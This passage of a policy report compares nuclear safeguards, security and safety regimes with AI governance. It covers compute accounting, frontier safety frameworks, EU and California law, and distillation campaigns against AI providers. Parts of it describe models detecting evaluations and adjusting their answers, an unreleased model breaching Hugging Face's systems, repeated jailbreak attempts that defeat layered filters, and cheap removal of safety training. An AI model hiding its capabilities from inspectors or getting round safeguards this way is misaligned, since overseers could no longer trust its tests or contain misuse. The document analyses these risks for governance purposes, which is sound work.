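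| Event | Suspect | Who could credibly check | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer abuses an account | The customer | The provider | An insider at a plant |
| A developer misuses its own model | The company | A national regulator | A national regulator checking an operator |
| A state breaks an agreement | The government | Foreign or international inspectors | IAEA safeguards |

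Use standards deal mainly with the abusive customer, so safeguards are the wrong model for most of what they have to do.

Models with published weights are closer in form to what safeguards address. Someone who downloads one holds the dangerous thing itself, much as a state holds plutonium, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that free tools let people run some of them on ordinary computers. In practice, applying safeguards to these models would require inspectors to visit millions of private homes and offices.

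### What could inspectors count?

Copying weights leaves no shortage in the accounts, so AI inspectors would have to count something else.

Chips are the obvious candidate, because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. Her equivalent of a nuclear inventory is a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips to cooling systems. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

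Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them, so a shortfall couldn't be blamed on an inaccurate scale. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000. It should now hold 115,000. If inspectors find 114,200, then 800 are missing.

Whether 800 chips matter depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Regulators have often used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to decide which training runs deserve extra scrutiny, according to Belfield. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second (an assumed figure), a run of that size takes

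**10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.**

The full 100,000 chips could do this in 29 days, while the missing 800 would need about ten years. A small loss of chips is therefore less alarming than a small loss of plutonium, but smugglers can move more than 800 chips. Gomes cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million of controlled chips in about eight months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to finish the same run in 18 months.

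A government could keep all its chips where it declared them and still use them to train a forbidden model, so inspectors would want to measure computing time as well as count the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring and control. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic, mostly for billing, but one company's records do not cover its competitors or privately owned data centres. Software can recognise AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it, but researchers have not systematically tested it against deliberate deception.

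Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Patterns of electricity use may help to tell the jobs apart, but Ansari found no published error rate for detecting training this way. Infrared images can reveal the heat of a hidden data centre.

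Chips that counted their own operations would be more informative. Developing them would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years, and getting enough of them into use would take another 4 years. Ansari argues that these chips need only make tampering evident, as an IAEA seal does, rather than resist every attack.

Inspectors could also count the training runs that companies declare and compare the declarations with records of chips and computing time. The declarations could be correct but incomplete, as Iraq's nuclear declarations were. One method Belfield describes is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run.

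| What to count | How to check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inventories, sales records, visits | Forbidden work on declared chips; smuggled chips in hidden sites |
| Computing time | Billing records, power use, meters on chips | Private sites outside the scheme; training disguised as other work or split between providers |
| Declared training runs | Comparison with chips and computing time | Undeclared runs; models that a developer distils or adapts with too little computing to count |

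All these counts are about building a model. They would not reveal that someone was misusing a finished model or had removed its protections. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents, which would use too little electricity for an inspector to detect from a bill.

The threshold would also need regular revision, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Accountancy could still support a treaty on large training runs, but it is little help in enforcing rules on what customers do.

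### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported an international AI agency similar to the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023) objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the two fields are very different. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, which are much weaker than the proposed agency. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called them "mostly powerless". *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a legal critique, found no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA.

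That judgement now looks dated. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The same month, a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI to be regulated in a similar way to nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). These statements are far from a treaty, but there is clearly now some appetite for international regulation.

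Belfield makes one of the fullest cases for an agency. The agency would set standards for advanced AI, check that countries and companies followed them, and help spread the technology's benefits, much as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear work. A separate agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty puts a similar condition on nuclear exports.

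He replies to three common criticisms:

- **Governments do not agree on the danger.** Belfield answers that testing each new generation of models will produce the evidence they need.
- **AI is intangible software.** He accepts this for the finished model but not for the training. By 2030, he expects, a leading training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, and inspectors could monitor it much as they monitor enrichment.
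- **The IAEA has failed.** Most assessments, he says, find it remarkably successful.

The reply about software is the best of the three, but it works only for training and doesn't help with copies of a finished model. Belfield concedes that his scheme would be much less attractive if developers learned to train leading models with less hardware or on scattered computers.

The IAEA's record is more mixed than his reply suggests. Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?* (2023) quotes an official work that found the agency "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race" for nearly forty years. That test is somewhat unfair, because governments never asked inspectors to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. But the same limit would be a serious problem for AI, because an agreement would have to bind the leaders, above all the United States and China. For them, the closest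 nuclear precedent is the limited inspection that the nuclear-weapon states accept voluntarily.

Hatz found that most of the works in her review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. They cite the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the large role of private companies and the lack of a shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. Many favor combining functions from several existing institutions. Her review also includes a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, who argues that verification could become about as manageable for AI as it has been for nuclear arms control if inspectors focus on hardware and researchers develop the methods in time.

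Enforcement is another weakness, because the IAEA depends on others to act on its reports. Brundage, who supports an AI agency, points to Iran, where inspectors established the main facts but the country was bombed anyway. He adds that warning time could be far shorter for AI, because some dangerous changes to a system might conceivably take only minutes.

Weak inspections are still better than none. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty until defectors exposed the work.

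### Which proposals separate safety, security and safeguards?

None of these works uses the three nuclear regimes as a plan for dividing AI governance. Hatz puts international institutions and domestic safety regulation in separate groups, which roughly matches the division between safeguards and safety. But she is sorting academic works by subject, not proposing separate regimes, and she has no group for physical protection.

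Belfield combines security, safeguards and safety. He writes that the IAEA "monitors the safety and security of facilities like nuclear power plants", and his proposed "safeguards" for AI would include risk thresholds, safety cases and protection against the theft of weights. But the IAEA has a right to inspect only for diversion. An AI agency of this kind would have powers over security and safety that governments have never given the IAEA, so the IAEA's existence is weak evidence that they would agree to such an agency.

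Brundage's version is similarly broad. His inspectors would check that no chips had gone missing, that nobody was carrying weights out on a thumb drive, and that AI systems met safety and security standards. In nuclear terms, a single inspection would cover safeguards, physical protection and safety.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* comes closest to using the division. It approves of how nuclear governance keeps safety and physical protection national and makes verification international, but it does not propose the same allocation for AI. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) uses the terms safety, security and safeguards, but to assess AI tools inside nuclear plants.

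### Inspecting what a model can do

Inspectors could not tell whether a particular model was dangerous by counting chips. They would have to test it, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the analogy with the IAEA fails here. An inspector can weigh plutonium or count centrifuges without being as clever as the people who made them, but the paper argues that an inspector has to be about as capable as an AI model to judge what it can do.

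A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, because no list of questions covers everything a model might do. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can check an entire store of 100 containers by measuring each one. A model, unlike plutonium, may also behave differently when it is inspected. The paper cites research in which leading models could detect that they were being evaluated with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and it reports that they adjust their answers when they do.

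Inspectors do not always need to be as skilled as the model they inspect, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. An inspector who could never write a piece of malware can still run it on an isolated computer to see whether it works. Inspectors could also use their own AI systems, as Brundage suggests, but they would have to know that those systems were reliable.

But these replies don't help when a model hides what it can do, because the inspector then has no result to check. The argument is therefore strongest against a treaty that limits models' capabilities, and much weaker against one that limits chips or training. It also affects national regulators, who would have to run the same kinds of test before letting a company sell access to a model.

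### Safety cases and licences for AI

Nuclear safety is a better starting point for use standards because it assigns the roles correctly. A company that runs something that could harm the public is responsible for preventing that harm, and a national regulator decides whether its precautions are good enough. The regulator must check the company's claims, but nobody has to treat the company as a suspected enemy.

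Belfield describes how such a system could grow. At first, companies would only notify the government of a large training run. Later, they might have to submit a safety case before starting one, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, the security of its weights and the planned tests. Eventually, regulators could also require approval before release. If independent tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could demand more tests, protections or training.

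The part of a safety case that dealt with abuse might follow the same pattern as one for a power failure at a reactor. For example, the company would have to:

1. identify the worst uses of the model, such as help in making a biological weapon
2. test how much the model would help someone with little training
3. show how often its filters stop dangerous requests
4. show that monitoring would catch an account that kept trying
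5. explain what staff would do if someone got through anyway

Hatz reports considerable interest in this approach. Several of the works she reviewed propose a single outside regulator to oversee development, testing and deployment, possibly modeled on the American nuclear and aviation regulators. Some propose letting private auditors examine a company's management and security but leaving the most important model tests to a public body. Others draw on nuclear liability law, which often makes operators responsible for damage, caps their liability and requires insurance. She finds this part of the literature quite optimistic.

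Companies change their models much more often than engineers rebuild a reactor, so a regulator that repeated the whole review each time would soon fall behind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* singles out for praise a possible solution that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medical devices with AI. A manufacturer can get a range of future changes approved in advance, and only changes outside that range need a new review. This would suit routine updates to an AI service, but it would be harder to apply when a new version has abilities that nobody predicted. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, and none used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

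Licensing also requires an operator. After a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can still punish the developer but can't order changes to the copies. Most control over an open model therefore has to come from the decision about whether to release it, rather than from continuing supervision as at a reactor.

### An abuser keeps trying

The calculations behind a nuclear safety case assume that failures, such as a flood reaching the generators, happen by chance. But people who want to abuse an AI model look for its weak points, and if a safeguard stops them, they come back with a better plan.

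Suppose a provider has three defences: a filter on requests, a check on answers and a review of each customer's activity. Each misses a dangerous request one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same request with a probability of

**1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.**

That may be good enough for a customer who makes one dangerous request by accident. Someone who means harm can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

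| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The table makes the defences look stronger than they are, because it leaves out what the abuser learns from his failures. He would notice which wording got further. Once he found wording that defeated all three defences, it would probably work nearly every time, for him and for anyone he told, until the provider fixed the fault. An average failure rate of one in a thousand would be very little help in predicting whether those later attempts would succeed.

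The calculation shows why account checks matter. If the provider closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an abuser has only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding before he needs a new account. Making new accounts expensive or hard to open protects the model even if the filters stay the same.

Governments plan for deliberate attacks on nuclear plants using a design basis threat, which describes the attacker a plant must be able to defeat, rather than accident statistics. AI regulators could do the same for abuse by describing the abuser a provider must be able to defeat, including his skills, his budget and the number of accounts he can open. The provider would have to show in its safety case that its defences hold against him. Testers playing that abuser could then attack the service, as mock intruders do at nuclear plants.

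This combination of a safety licence and a security threat is inferred from nuclear practice. It means use standards can't copy nuclear safety alone. The regulator would also need people who understand attackers, including criminals and foreign agencies, some of whom would also be trying to steal the weights.

Some of the harm from deployed models is accidental. For example, a model might give a patient the wrong dose or delete a company's records. Ordinary safety methods apply much more directly to those cases.

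### Sharing reports of abuse

AI companies could benefit from sharing reports of abuse, as nuclear operators benefit from sharing accident reports, because a trick that defeats one provider's filters may also work on another's. Hatz describes proposals to copy the reporting systems of nuclear power and aviation, including one by Ortega, who wants developers to decide in advance which events they must report. Krawec suggests that companies could start voluntarily by publishing incidents and known cases of misuse alongside the information they already release about their models.

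However, publishing everything would be a mistake, because others could use a detailed account of a successful attack to repeat it until every affected provider has fixed the fault. If the attack works on a model with published weights, they may be able to repeat it indefinitely. Companies could share the technical details with each other in confidence and publish only the type of harm, the number of cases and whether they had solved the problem.

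Confidential sharing can keep information from the companies that need it. Japanese officials, for example, could not tell the power companies what they had learned in the American briefings on B.5.b. An AI reporting system would therefore need a rule that any provider with the same weakness as the one reported gets the details quickly, even if it competes with the company that reported it.

Sharing across borders would be harder still. Hatz cites a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China. It found that cooperating on complex technologies requires close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A report on how someone got past a model's filters may likewise reveal how those filters work. An American company might send such a report to an American competitor but not to a Chinese one, even though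 the same abuser could be a customer of all three.

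## Do AI developers, standards bodies and laws already separate weights from use?

AI developers and lawmakers mostly write separate requirements for protecting weights and for preventing misuse, but they put both in one document and have the same people check them. This is more like one nuclear regulator with two departments than the split between national authorities and the IAEA. Technical standards separate the two jobs further, mainly because different specialists wrote them for different readers.

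### Anthropic's two standards of 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, separated weights from use most clearly. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with two standards. The Deployment Standard covered safe use of a model by customers and employees, and the Security Standard covered protection of the weights from theft and tampering.

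To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to show that its misuse protections would withstand persistent attacks. The protections had to make it highly unlikely that testers with realistic resources could consistently get dangerous help, and staff had to find and fix successful attacks quickly. The ASL-3 Security Standard had its own criteria, including tight control of access to the weights, checks on the software used to build models, and plans for independent testing by outside experts. Anthropic expected meeting the Security Standard to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

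The Security Standard also specified which attackers it covered. The list included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not states that single out Anthropic. It resembles a nuclear design basis threat, except that Anthropic drew it up itself.

The standards that applied depended on which capability threshold a model reached. If a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it had to meet both ASL-3 standards. If it could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it had to meet only the Security Standard. In that case, Anthropic also had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

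The consequences of failing to meet each standard also differed. If Anthropic could not meet the Deployment Standard, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a less capable one. If it could not meet the Security Standard, it would delete the weights. It could continue training once it met the Security Standard, even if the misuse protections were not ready. This order makes sense because weights can be stolen during training, before customers have access to the model.

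Anthropic activated both standards together when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Earlier that month, it had narrowed the Security Standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting an unrestricted model, and that a widely shared trick for defeating the filters was more likely to cause this than a theft. So even with two separate standards, Anthropic decided how well to guard the weights partly by comparing theft with misuse.

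### What the 2026 policy changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), no longer sets two standards for each future capability level. It calls for one strong argument that dangerous people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

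Under that argument, the measures are still separate. For a model that could help a beginner make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, a developer would probably need restrictions that are hard to get around, plus precautions against opportunistic theft. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon, both the restrictions and the precautions would have to withstand well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thinks this would probably require protecting the weights at about RAND's SL4.

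These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. For the first kind of model, it plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. The ASLs now describe only the protections on current models, so the two 2025 standards no longer determine in advance what a more capable model will need.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to achieve some of the protections planned for higher levels. None of these reasons was that separate standards for theft and misuse had worked badly, so the change is weak evidence against separating them.

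Anthropic's new policy also recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers use internal rules and monitoring to stop their own staff, including the chief executive, from misusing their models. Neither ordinary weight protection nor rules for customers would cover this misuse. The recommendation addresses part of the danger that most resembles nuclear diversion, but the developer would still be monitoring itself.

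### When each requirement begins

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also separate the two kinds of protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs enough protection before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs protection during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) distinguishes "security mitigations", which protect the weights, from "deployment mitigations", which counter misuse and harmful behaviour by the model itself.

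The table shows what particular thresholds require. The OpenAI rows rely on a commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

| Threshold | Weight protection | Misuse protections |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: helps a beginner make a weapon of mass destruction | ASL-3 Security Standard | ASL-3 Deployment Standard |
| Anthropic, 2025: does an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 Security Standard | No higher standard |
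| OpenAI: High ability in biology or chemistry | Security controls | Required for external deployment |
| OpenAI: High ability to improve AI | Security controls | Not required |
| Google DeepMind: gives significant help with a weapon of mass destruction | RAND's SL2 with additions | Required for external deployment, with a safety case |
| Google DeepMind: fully automates AI research teams | About SL4 | Required for external and high-risk internal deployment, with a safety case |

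All three frameworks require protections on both the weights and the use of a model that crosses a weapons threshold. At the AI research thresholds, Anthropic's 2025 policy and OpenAI's framework require only weight protection, apart from measures against the model's own misbehaviour. Someone who stole a model that can do AI research could use it to build stronger models, while the same model may give an ordinary customer little help with a weapon.

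The two requirements also start at different times. When a Google DeepMind model crosses a weapons threshold, the company needs adequate weight protection before it can accept the risk of developing the model further, but it needs misuse protections only before external deployment. Anthropic's 2025 rule on training had a similar effect. The different timing is a practical reason to write two requirements, even if one team manages both.

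Google DeepMind bases the security level partly on who would misuse the model. It recommends SL2 with additions for a model that helps with weapons, because the people who would gain most from this help are unlikely to be highly skilled thieves. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it excluded sophisticated insiders. Both arguments depend on the thief keeping the weights. If a skilled thief published them instead, many less skilled people would have an unrestricted model without stealing anything.

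Google DeepMind may also accept weaker security if other developers don't protect similar models any better, or if it judges that publishing the weights would do more good than harm. Its security levels are therefore more like recommendations for the field than fixed requirements for the company.

OpenAI may replace the 2025 rules described above. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet that threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without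 human guidance at each step.

### Who checks the companies

None of the three companies has separate overseers for protecting weights and preventing misuse. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends both kinds of protection, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee supervises. Google DeepMind leaves its decisions to an unspecified "appropriate governance function". A commentary on its framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and external accountability limited.

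Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the protections are adequate. They report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it does not judge the results.

Anthropic also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must get an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the risk, though the Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers must have expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but the policy does not mention expertise in preventing theft. That is an odd gap in a policy that relies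 on weight protection, although Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers with different specialities.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this itself, but an outside inspector with regular access might have found the problem much sooner.

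### The European code and California's law

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. Its chapter on safety and security has separate commitments for the two jobs:

- **Misuse:** companies commit to "appropriate safety mitigations along the entire model lifecycle". Examples include filtering requests and answers, training a model to refuse, and giving access in stages. These measures must also hold up against people who try to get around them.
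- **Weights:** companies commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure". Each company has to define the attackers that its security should stop, including insiders.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, based a template for company policies mainly on this chapter and kept the same two headings (METR, 2025).

The code also exempts companies from the security commitment for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But the code doesn't exempt these models from misuse protections, even though an abuser could download the stronger model too. Google DeepMind's framework is more consistent because the company considers what other public models offer when judging both kinds of protection.

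The European Commission's AI Office supervises both commitments. Companies that do not sign the code must meet the Act's duties in another way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Among other topics, the framework must cover practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Misuse falls under a general duty to describe "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks" and has no item of its own. These risks include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction.

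SB 53 does not set a minimum strength for weight security or for protections against misuse. A company could comply with weak protections of both kinds if it described them honestly and then maintained them. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation involving either kind.

The European code and SB 53 differ more over what happens after a theft. Under the code, a company should report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The European rule is much closer to the nuclear duty to warn other countries after a theft.

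These laws have led companies to publish additional documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the European code and California's law. The framework's contents list has separate sections on safety mitigations and security risk management. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. At both companies, the additional document separates legal duties from voluntary commitments but keeps weights and use together.

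### A federal proposal

Congress had not passed a comparable law by December 2026. One of the bills before it was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those that did not at least $1 million a day. The tests would include attempts to bypass a model's misuse protections.

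The bill treats weights mainly as something the government may need to examine. If the department asked, a developer would have to hand over its weights, code and training data. This could make the tests much better, but it would also create another copy of the weights to guard. The bill has no separate standard for how developers should protect their own weights, so it would not create two regimes, one for weights and one for use.

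### Technical standards

Security engineers work from more detailed documents than these laws and policies. Many start with SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security measures from the American standards agency NIST. An "overlay" selects measures from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, known as COSAiS, with five uses in mind:

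1. using generative AI, such as a chatbot
2. using and adapting AI that makes predictions
3. using a single AI agent, which can take actions by itself
4. using several agents together
5. developing AI models

The first four are mainly for organisations that use AI, and the last is for developers. This differs from a division between use and weights because "use" has a different meaning here. A hospital that followed an overlay for chatbots would protect its own data and computers, but it would not prevent its staff or patients from asking the chatbot for malware. An organisation that adapts a model may also hold a copy of the weights, so weight protection cannot belong only to the developers' overlay.

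The best-known guidance on application security is the *Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Its 2025 list starts with prompt injection, in which someone writes text that makes a model ignore its instructions. OWASP counts attempts to defeat a model's misuse protections as prompt injection, so the list covers part of what use standards would have to address.

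Theft has become less prominent in the OWASP list. An earlier edition had "model theft" as its tenth entry. The 2025 edition dropped that entry and covers copying a model through large numbers of queries under "unbounded consumption", along with attacks that run up a company's computing bill. This suits the list's readers, who mostly build products on a model that another company runs and so hold no weights that could be stolen.

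Guidance for people who do hold weights has a different gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO 27001, with the needs of data centres that train leading models. It found that the standards remain useful but were not designed for such data centres.

The standards do not define weights as a critical asset. They also do not adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. Checkpoints are portable, and a thief may find them easier to reach than the final version. Ordinary security equipment inspects traffic entering and leaving a building, but during training enormous amounts of data also move between chips inside the building, often too fast for that equipment to inspect.

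The foundation recommends adapting NIST's strictest set of controls in a new overlay, guarding checkpoint storage as closely as the most sensitive systems, and agreeing on terms for incidents such as the theft of weights. The draft SL5 standard already tries to fill part of this gap for the most dangerous models.

The gap analysis covers only single-owner data centres used only to train models. It leaves out data centres where models handle customers' requests, which is where theft and misuse are hardest to separate. OWASP's list covers the applications that send those requests. A company that followed both would still need other guidance on protecting weights while a model serves customers.

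### Which kinds of separation exist

Separate requirements for weights and use are common, but separate documents exist mainly among technical standards. None of the companies or legal schemes covered here has created separate overseers for the two. There is therefore little direct evidence about how two full regimes would work, but these cases show that requirements can be separate without separate documents or overseers.

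| Framework | Separate requirements? | Separate documents? | Separate overseers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes, two standards with their own criteria | No | No, the same executives approve both |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Partly, separate measures under one argument | No | No, although outside reviewers may divide the work |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | No | No, the same internal group advises on both |
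| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Yes | No | None specified |
| EU code of practice | Yes, two commitments | No, one chapter covers both | No, the AI Office supervises both |
| California's SB 53 | Partly, only weight security has its own item | No, one published framework covers both | No, the Attorney General enforces both |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | No, it has no separate standard for protecting weights | No | No, the Department of Energy would run the programme |
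| Technical standards | Yes, but neither side is complete | Often, for data centres and for applications | Different bodies write them, and no single body enforces them |

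## Which AI threats cross the line between weights and use, and could separate regimes handle them?

Separate requirements for weights and use work well when it is clear which set an incident falls under, but some threats are hard to classify. A rival can copy a model's skills from its answers, outsiders can use a restricted model without stealing it, AI agents can misbehave inside the company that made them, and a developer can give its weights away. This section assigns these cases to one regime or the other by inference, based on what each regime could detect and stop.

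### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. A competitor can also distil a developer's model by buying access to it, asking it a great many questions and training on the answers.

Even a few thousand answers from one AI model can help train another, a method called distillation. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and a developer using it still needs advanced computers.

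Some distillation campaigns are much larger. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

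The defences that guard weights would not have stopped this. If each answer was 1,000 words long (an assumed figure), all the answers together came to

**16,000,000 × 1,000 words × 48 bits = 768 billion bits, or about 0.1 terabytes.**

That is much less data than the weights of a leading model, and it left through the connection Anthropic uses to answer its customers. A bandwidth limit tight enough to prevent it would have shut down the service.

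Filters on harmful requests would not have helped much either, because a request for a careful data analysis is harmless. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach without bad intent. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for repetitive requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers.

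### The American accusations and China's replies

On 8 September 2026 the US government accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, along with the three companies that Anthropic had named. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also said that the companies' systems switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and test whether the provider is deliberately spoiling its answers.

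The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. This discrepancy doesn't refute the main allegation, which fits what Anthropic had found in its own records, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Its foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry also accused Washington of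 a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. At talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but had promised nothing specific.

The commerce ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and it is not illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, and using thousands of false accounts to get around a ban is not ordinary research. It is less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

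Some of the benefit has reached the Chinese military. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), based on a Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents, found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which they could do without stealing any weights.

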